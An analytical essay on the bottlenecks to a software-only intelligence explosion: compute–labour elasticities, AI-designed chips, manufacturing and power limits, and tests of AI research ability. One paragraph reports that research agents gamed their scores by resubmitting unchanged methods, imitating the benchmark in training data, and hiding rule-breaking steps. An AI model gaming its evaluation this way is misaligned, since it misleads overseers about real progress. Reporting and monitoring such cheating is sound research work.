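The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs in the same company and year. The sources may define experiments differently. An error in the ratio would not bias the results if it were the same factor everywhere, but it would if companies had changed how they divide their chips between experiments and final training runs.

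Other figures are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Reliable wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for three early years, OpenAI, and the rest come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. They repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-scale experiments |
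|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. The second column does stay near or below 0. But in the first column, one change in how they calculated prices lowered the elasticity from 2.58, which would make labour and compute substitutes, to 0.89, which would make them complements but is too close to 1 to be sure. The finding that labour can easily replace compute is therefore less robust than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the results inconclusive.

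If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1 and the number of experiments stays fixed, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find in this way, a fixed staff of people could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

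### Cheaper experiments on the same chips

Better algorithms can let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If they halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can test twice as many changes on models of that ability. Davidson thinks this undermines the sceptics' argument, since compute matters to research only as a means of running experiments.

The formula supports him. Suppose doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run both twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of ρ, so effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, as it did when labour was the only input. Growth then speeds up if r is above 1, however poorly labour substitutes for experiments.

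The two inputs may not grow equally fast. Let δ be the number of times that experiments double when software efficiency doubles, and suppose that the number of artificial researchers still rises in proportion to efficiency. In the Cobb–Douglas case, growth speeds up if

[α + (1−α)·δ] · r > 1

If labour and experiments are complements, whichever grows more slowly eventually limits the rate of progress, so for δ up to 1 the condition becomes δ·r > 1. The next table shows the value r must exceed, based on Ho and Whitfill's estimate that labour has a third of the weight.

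| How fast experiments get cheaper | Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) | Complements (ρ below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (δ = 0) | 3 | No value is high enough |
| Half as fast as software improves (δ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Four-fifths as fast (δ = 0.8) | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| As fast as software improves (δ = 1) | 1 | 1 |

Ho and Whitfill considered the Cobb–Douglas case with no fall in the cost of experiments. Dividing their estimates of r by three put every estimate below the threshold. Davidson, who also starts from Cobb–Douglas, believes the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion. Both views could be reasonable, because in the table a change in δ from 0 to 1 matters as much as a threefold change in r.

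Nobody has measured δ. It could well be below 1, because an algorithm that reduces the compute needed to run artificial researchers may not reduce the compute needed to train the models they experiment on. It would, however, reduce the compute needed for experiments that test ways of using a model or of producing data with it.

### When only large experiments count

Reducing the computing power each experiment needs solves the problem only if researchers keep experimenting on models of the same ability. Companies have generally used better algorithms to build more capable models, and they want to know what will work in their next model.

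In comments on the forum version, Davidson defines a near-frontier experiment as one that uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run. A company with enough compute for five of its largest training runs a year can do 500 such experiments in that time. If its software becomes twice as efficient and it uses the gain to train a more capable model, the largest run still takes a fifth of its yearly compute, so it can still do only 500 experiments. Better algorithms make the experiments more informative about advanced models but do not increase their number, so δ is 0.

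The company could avoid this for a while by holding its best model at its current capability and using each gain in efficiency to run more experiments at that level. The loop would then produce more and more researchers of roughly the same ability, and the company could later use them and their discoveries to train a better model. This approach would not help with methods that work only in models larger than any the company has trained.

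Large experiments also take time. If each one takes a month and each discovery depends on the one before, a laboratory can make at most twelve discoveries a year in that line of research, however many researchers it has. Davidson agrees that this would slow research somewhat, but he expects better designs and faster experiments to reduce the delay.

His main argument against the frontier-scale version is that software progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. A commenter replied that the number of experiments each company could run need not have fallen. A company that spends half its training budget on experiments at a thousandth of full scale can run 500 of them, whether the budget is $1 million or $100 million.

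Even if the number of large experiments held steady, past progress is hard to reconcile with the strict view that labour cannot replace them. Whitfill and Wu assume that this number is constant in their data. With an elasticity near 0, the growing staff would then have added nothing to research effort, and progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Progress did not slow, so either labour can partly replace large experiments or something else kept progress going, the obvious candidate being the growth in computing power.

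### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms help models of any size, while others help only large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago team's study of this distinction. The team surveyed well-documented families of language models, then tested several algorithms on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). For each algorithm, they measured how much more computation the model would need to do equally well without it.

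Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 3.5. One of them, layer normalization, keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range and had already proved useful on the much smaller networks of 2016. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, brought no saving in training at this size. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, and its value became clear only later. The team estimates that the transformer brings a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models. Josephson estimates that algorithms whose benefits depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better algorithms.

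DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is his example of progress despite a shortage of chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's engineers achieved most of this reduction through better algorithms, which made up for the lack of hardware. But the most important of these algorithms work best in large models, so DeepSeek still needed enough hardware to train one.

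The 99% figure needs caution. It comes mostly from one very large discovery, the transformer, and a few later ones that built on it. The team ran its own tests at a single small scale and relied on earlier papers for the rest. The team also left out the later stages of training and methods that let a model reason for longer, which have produced much of the recent progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests the point at several scales. The researchers trained a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without the improvements made after 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The gains they measured at small scale were modest, and they looked for larger ones by comparing how the designs improved with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as efficiency growth of about 1.5 times a year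 at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Over five years, these rates compound to gains of about 8 times and nearly 100 times.

In a loop on fixed hardware, researchers who tested everything on small models would miss much of what an algorithm can do. And if part of past software progress came from running old ideas on bigger computers, that part would stop once the supply of chips stopped growing. Estimates of r based on past progress would then be too high for a software-only intelligence explosion.

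But small experiments can be enough to discover an algorithm whose advantage depends on scale. Suppose that a method gives no advantage in the smallest model, a gain of 1 times, and that the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who tested the three smallest scales would measure gains of 1, 2 and 4 times, and could predict a gain of 64 times at a million times the smallest scale. The prediction might be wrong, and small experiments would show no such trend for a method that does harm below some threshold. Still, skill at learning from small models might replace computing power.

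Whitfill and Wu's model includes the skill of extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments than it could at full size. As long as that ratio stays fixed, it has no effect on whether growth explodes. But if artificial researchers keep getting better at extrapolation, they can run more useful experiments on the same chips, even when only frontier-scale results count. These gains must have a limit, and Davidson accepts that researchers might learn nothing from an experiment a billionth the size of the largest run.

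Josephson replies to Davidson that the experiments laboratories now call small use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, a vast amount of compute by the standards of a few years ago. He suspects that experiments of this size are enough to identify promising algorithms without constant runs at the frontier. This explains how companies with plenty of compute kept making progress, but it also supports Davidson's argument. If a few hundred chips are enough for a useful test, a company with a hundred thousand can run hundreds of tests at once, and better researchers would choose better tests.

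### Asking researchers and testing them

Interviews are another way to estimate the ceiling. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine a company staffed by AI copies that could do everything a human employee does at a computer, 30 times faster. The company had extra compute to run the copies, in addition to its normal supply. Each researcher considered a real project of at least a month and estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished it.

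The researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a likely bottleneck, but thought that AI labour could get far more out of it by designing and prioritising experiments better. They guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty. If those figures were ceilings, and labour and compute had equal weight, ρ would lie between −1 and about −0.23, a tighter bottleneck than Davidson expects. But the workforce they imagined was abundant rather than unlimited, so the true ceilings would be somewhat higher.

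A randomised trial could give better evidence than guesses about how much AI progress depends on compute. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they made, and Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the evidence they would like AI companies to produce. They acknowledged that it would be expensive and suggested using AI labour in place of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. New theory has not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can take over from human labour, but leaves a full account of compute to later work.

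The managers' survey could settle only part of the dispute. By the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers alone would speed up progress by 47% if Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right, and not at all if the inputs are perfect complements. A careful manager might well notice that difference. But the gain would be 37% at ρ = −0.5, 40% at ρ = −0.2 and 41% at ρ = 0, and nobody can judge research progress finely enough to tell these apart. Yet the three values of ρ have very different implications for how far adding researchers alone could speed up progress. The limit is 4 times the original speed at ρ = −0.5 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2, and there is no limit at ρ = 0.

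A trial could only tell them apart by changing the amount of labour by far more than a factor of two. With a hundred times the labour, the formula gives gains of 3.3, 6 and 10 times. A laboratory can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give one team a hundred times as many artificial researchers as another and give both the same compute for experiments.

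## What chip design ability adds, and what chip production limits

A software-only explosion is limited to the chips that already exist. Defenders of the loop add that chip design is also intellectual work. An AI that was superhuman at it could design chips that do more computation for the same money or electricity, easing the shortage of computing power for experiments. OpenAI (2026) described such a loop in June when it announced Jalapeño, the first chip it had designed itself, saying that better infrastructure leads to more capable models, which help engineers design the next infrastructure. But manufacturing and installing new chips still takes a long time, however good the design is.

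### From an idea to an installed chip

Architects first decide what a chip should do and how to divide it into parts. Engineers then write its logic in code that describes circuits, and verify it, mostly by simulating it and checking the results against the specification. In physical design, they use software to set the position of every component and wire. They then send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called "tape-out".

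The manufacturer then makes masks, which carry the patterns for printing circuits onto silicon wafers, and produces a few samples. Engineers test the samples, write software for them and correct any faults, which can mean paying for new masks. Volume production starts only after this, and the finished chips still need memory, circuit boards, racks, cooling and a data centre with enough power.

A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, puts the design cycle at 18 to 24 months and reports that AI is cutting it to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño is the best documented recent case. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

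| Step | Kind of work | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, architecture, logic, verification and layout | Mainly thinking | Mid-2024 to November 2025, about 16 months |
| First samples | Physical | About 6 months |
| Testing, software and corrections | Both | From about May 2026, with a revised version in manufacture by August |
| First installation | Physical | Planned for the end of 2026, 13 months after tape-out |
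| Volume production | Physical | During 2027, mostly towards the end of the year |

The process takes about 29 months from the first hires to the first planned installation. If an AI had instantly done everything before tape-out, the process would still have taken 13 months, which is a little over twice as fast. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took about ten months to go from the tape-out of its Rubin chip in October 2025 to the first shipments.

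Companies can work on more than one generation of chips at once. OpenAI is already far along in developing Jalapeño's successor and has begun work on a third chip. New designs can therefore appear more often than every 29 months, but a chip doesn't add to researchers' computing power until it is running in a data centre.

### AlphaChip

The longest dispute about AI in chip design concerns one step of physical design, the placement of macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays and processor cores. Their positions affect a chip's speed, size and power use. Google researchers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that their program, later named AlphaChip, could take under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat human ones on every key measure.

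AlphaChip divides the chip's area into a grid and places one macro at a time. When it has placed them all, another program positions the smaller components and scores the layout for wire length, density and congestion. AlphaChip uses the score to adjust its future choices, a method called reinforcement learning. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits it as the first system to treat placement this way, but criticises it for needing a great many attempts to learn.

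*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that AlphaChip did worse than both human experts and simulated annealing, a much older technique that tries random changes to a layout and becomes less and less willing to accept bad ones. AlphaChip's creators replied to an early version of these tests in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected that the critics had skipped pre-training (practice on other chips), used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated manufacturing technology. Without pre-training, AlphaChip took 48 hours on one open-source processor to approach the results it could reach in 6 hours with it.

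By November 2025 the critics had rerun the tests with Google's own pre-trained model, added designs for more modern manufacturing, and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested. Human experts and simulated annealing still did better, with far fewer computing resources. Cheng and colleagues add that Google has never fully released the data and code behind the *Nature* paper.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of the TPU, Google's AI processor, 15 in another and 25 in a third. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but the tools' licences forbid publishing the details. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it in 2024.

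Google is unlikely to put bad layouts into processors its AI business depends on, so its use of AlphaChip's layouts is good evidence that AlphaChip works. But this doesn't show that other methods would have done worse, and the public tests comparing them favour the critics. Both sides have commercial interests. Anna Goldie and colleagues complain that Igor Markov, a leading critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a chip design company that investors valued at $4 billion, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

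Even if all the claims made for AlphaChip were true, they would be a small part of the defenders' case, because AlphaChip only arranges blocks that people have already designed.

### From circuits to whole processors

Other AI systems have designed some of the circuits themselves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a program-writing system that proposed a circuit for Google's processors (TPUs). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, found the circuit counterintuitive and efficient, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that engineers built it into the next generation of TPUs. Engineers now use the system regularly in TPU design.

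Researchers at Berkeley used AlphaEvolve to design a rule for what a processor should discard from its fast memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that in two days their system beat the best previous rule by 5.3% on Google's workloads. On an older benchmark that engineers had already studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Diminishing returns evidently apply to hardware as well. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, says the work still needs a lot of human guidance.

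Jalapeño is more informative, because it exists as a physical chip and OpenAI has published some measurements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, OpenAI reported that AI improved on human designs by 56% for one multiplier circuit, 21% for another arithmetic block and 10% for a third. But the units that contain such circuits shrank by only 8% and 10%. Shrinking a unit by 10% makes room for about 11% more units in the same area, which is useful but far less than a tenfold improvement in the chip.

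The chip as a whole did better than that. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems it was tested against. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests but otherwise relied on OpenAI's numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin the fairer comparison, and still put Jalapeño ahead of it per watt and about level with it per dollar. Much of this advantage probably comes from the architecture, which people designed.

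OpenAI also credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. (The 16 months in the table include hiring the team.) Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without AI. In June, Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively OpenAI had used AI. Shan and colleagues believe that AI did speed up the work, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

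Several groups have gone further and let AI do nearly all the design work on simpler chips. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an AI agent a 219-word specification, and in 12 hours it produced the complete layout of a processor. They compare its performance with that of a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, notes that nobody had manufactured the processor and that the agent used an academic model of a factory process instead of a real one. The sequel, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), describes an agent that spent 80 hours designing a chip for running AI models. In November, *ChipOmni* (2026) reported a small system with a processor, memory and connections to other devices. Its layout contained 224,181 basic logic components and passed the standard checks before manufacture, with no human help after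 the start.

A few groups also claim better performance than existing chips. Redwood, a design by the startup Architect Labs, took under two weeks to develop from a specification by two human architects. Its makers project 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer, but it has so far run only on a reprogrammable chip. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes Frostbite, a processor with a claimed 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. That figure also comes from tests before manufacture, and it falls to 3.83 on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned.

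Vendors of commercial design software also advertise large speed-ups, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that all the figures came from the vendors or their customers. AI can now take a modest processor from a short specification to a layout, and can improve parts of an advanced one. But no one has yet shown that it can design an entire chip that beats the best human work once manufactured.

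### Three loops at three speeds

Forethought separates three feedback loops by what the AI improves.

| Loop | What AI improves | What must happen before the gain arrives | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | Testing, and often training a new model | Days to months |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and how factories make them | Tape-out, manufacture and installation | A year or more |
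| Chip production | The number of chips that industry can make | Building factories, machinery and supply chains | Several years |

The software loop is fastest partly because a company can copy a better algorithm to all its chips at once. A better chip design can't improve chips already in use, so it adds to total computing power only as factories make new chips. Building more factories takes even longer, because it requires land, electricity and specialised machines, and the makers of those machines may have to expand first.

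By producing better chips or more of them, the slower loops would raise the limit that fixed hardware sets on the software loop, and could restart a software loop that had run short of experiments. But if the software loop stalled after three months and an AI only then started designing a better chip, that chip would not reach data centres for about a year.

The difference in speed is already visible at Google. Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's AI infrastructure, says Google has to double its capacity for producing AI output about every six months (张, *谷歌AI基建主管谈*). He attributes most of the increase to continual improvements in software and models.

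### An illustrative example of stock and delay

As an invented example, suppose a company has 1 unit of computing power and buys chips that add 1 unit a year. At the start, an AI designs a chip that is ten times better. The new chip reaches production after 18 months and then adds 10 units a year.

| Month | Total with the old design | Total with the new design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
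| 18 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

At month 30 the total is 12.5 units: the original 1, 1.5 from the old design before the switch, and 10 from the new design in the following year. Without the new design, the total would be 3.5. The new design makes no difference before month 18, whereas a tenfold gain in software efficiency at the start would have made the 2 units at month 12 do the work of 20.

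The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If production of the new chip increases steadily over a year, as factories usually require, the total at month 30 is 8. If the new chip is only twice as good, which is closer to what OpenAI measured for Jalapeño, the total is 4.5.

Google has a project that resembles the example. Engineers expect its processor to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the latest TPUs (James 2026, *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip*). It will enter service in 2028 at the earliest, about a year and a half after the news came out, according to a Swedish report (Dagens PS, *Hemligt Google-chip får Alphabet-aktien att stiga*).

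Frozen v2 would get its efficiency from having part of the architecture of Gemini, Google's main AI model, etched into the silicon. This makes it a risky choice when AI software is improving quickly. If AI researchers found a much better architecture in 2027, the chip might be out of date before anyone installed it.

### Power, memory and packaging

Making more AI chips requires more of each component and manufacturing step, and the scarcest one limits output. Jalapeño combines a processor made by Taiwan's TSMC with stacks of fast memory that probably come from Samsung. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data at high speed. If TSMC could make ten times as many processors, but memory and packaging firms could only triple their output, chip production would only triple.

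Memory can also limit what a better chip design achieves. OpenAI explains that when a model writes its answer token by token, its speed depends more on how fast data arrive from memory than on how fast the chip calculates. A chip that could calculate ten times faster but had the same memory would therefore be idle most of the time.

In 2026, though, the companies that run the largest data centres complain most about power. Shan and colleagues report that electricity limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, and that Nvidia's engineers said much the same about data centres generally at an industry conference. Getting a grid connection often takes longer than building a data centre and filling it with chips. Vahdat also considers power the most basic constraint on AI infrastructure, ahead of chips and manufacturing capacity.

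When power is the limit, better chips can help. A chip that does twice the work per watt doubles the computation a data centre can do, and the owner can get this gain by replacing old chips, without waiting for a new grid connection. The effect on power use in the example depends on what "ten times better" means. If the new chip does ten times the computation on the same power, the company's electricity use grows no faster than before. If it is ten times cheaper but no more efficient, the company needs ten times as much new power each year to run what it buys.

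Goldie uses a similar argument to promote Ricursive. She expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and says that since nobody wants to build 10,000 times as many data centres, chips must make better use of power, wafers and factories. Infobae also quotes her as hoping to design a chip in a week, which would make specialised chips worthwhile for many more purposes. Manufacturing would still take months, so faster design would increase the variety of chips much more than it would speed up the arrival of any one of them.

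### Whether AI could speed up the physical work

Defenders reply that intelligence can also reduce physical delays. AI could plan construction, schedule factories, find faults in production and design better chipmaking machines. It could direct human workers until robots were good enough to replace them, and the robots could then build more factories and more robots. If so, the delays in the table would apply only while people run the economy.

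Some evidence supports the modest version of this claim. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts its hardware's performance to within 5%, so engineers can try out software before they have the chips. Once Jalapeño samples arrived, AI helped the team get three unplanned models running well on them within two months. For selected parts of one model, it wrote code that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' version. AI can therefore save time after tape-out as well as before it. However, these savings are all in testing and programming, and the about six months before the first samples arrived were mostly manufacturing.

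Money and urgency can also overcome physical bottlenecks. The AI company xAI runs much of Colossus 2, one of the largest data centres, on gas turbines at the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. A superhuman planner might find many more solutions like this. But only a few suppliers make the turbines, and if every data centre ordered from them, there would soon be a wait for turbines too.

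The argument for robots that build chip factories is still mostly extrapolation from AI's success with code and circuits. A robot that installs machinery would have to learn partly in the real world, as self-driving cars did, and a new factory may need months of production before its engineers know how well it works. Even if AI shortened these steps considerably, the chip production loop could still be much slower than the other two. Existing robots and suppliers would also limit how quickly the first robot-built factory could be built.

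## How well AI systems do AI research, and whether progress has sped up

Of the three loops, only the software loop could run away within months, and it depends on how well AI systems do AI research. AI now outperforms people on research problems that come with a score, but in a careful test on two open-ended questions, it failed on both. AI companies report that their systems do a growing share of everyday research, and since autumn 2026 there has been some evidence from inside one company that this has sped up progress.

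### Research problems with a score

Anthropic gives every new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

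The figure of 52 depends on how much waste the original code contained, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The gain from one model to the next is more informative, because every model starts from the same code. The comparison with people covers a single working day, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a larger problem, whether a weak AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, but worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people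 chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a broader test on ten known faults of AI models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score before trying again. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

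(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model starts at 60% and training brings it to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero. Methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities did not count.

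For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea of their own. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

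The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt each and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' best method was the highest scorer of about 150. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 3 points, the winner would score about 8 points above its true value. The improvements still seem real, since they also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

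Agents also sometimes cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and excluded 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. In an unmonitored loop, the resulting scores would have been mistaken for progress.

One experiment comes close to an actual step in the loop of AI improving AI. Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the result approached the released model's scores on the ten faults after about 2,400 training examples. Published training methods use a hundred to a thousand times as many. The experiment covered a small part of building a model, and people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them.

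This evidence establishes superhuman research ability in the weakest sense, where someone else has chosen the question and the scoring. The difference in cost, $4 an hour against $150, is also relevant to the economic sense, but only for problems that have a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research, the work of making AI act as its makers intend, has no score. The results can look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

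### Questions without a score

Narayanan and Kapoor have helped to test AI on less measurable research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers give an AI agent the main question of a paper that has been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. That paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

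They tried this with two papers. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on rented chips and full web access.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
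|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the surrounding software. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

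The agents did poorly when those hypotheses ran into problems. They tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer rejected draft after draft for many of the same reasons the human graders gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

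Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to check whether the first setup had held the agents back. The new agent used more realistic data but, like the earlier agents, ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new. It spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers make a very small sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The detailed logs strengthen the evidence somewhat, since similar faults appeared in every run. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced how the team chose papers or interpreted the logs. They have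 published the reviews and most of the other records so that others can check them. They could not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in advanced AI research.

Clark argues again, in the Anthropic essay he co-wrote, that AI progress rarely needs this kind of research. If he is right, the failures matter less. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

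Even a low success rate could be useful if someone could reliably pick out the good papers. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, a good paper would cost about $60,000 in model use, plus the chips. The agents' reviewer correctly rejected the drafts of both papers, but the test included no good paper, so it cannot show whether the reviewer would have recognised one.

Anthropic also reports success on open-ended work, but it uses "open-ended" differently. Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to find out why. Claude had to work out its own method, but it could confirm its answer by triggering the crash and then stopping it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no comparable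 way to tell whether they were right.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had been given the outcome of the session, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

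The researchers had chosen badly in all 129 cases, so winning most of them does not show that the models have better judgement. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of the cases with bad choices and 20% of those with good ones would win 42% overall. The rise in the win rate over five months is stronger evidence than the win rate itself, and it suggests that judgement can improve along with other abilities.

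### The laboratories' own accounts

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first version of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person takes part.

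Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

These shares aren't enough to work out how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast, by the formula for partly automated work. If the 64% at level 3 also took half as long, research would go 2.4 times as fast. The index alone isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth, and both ignore any time spent waiting for experiments.

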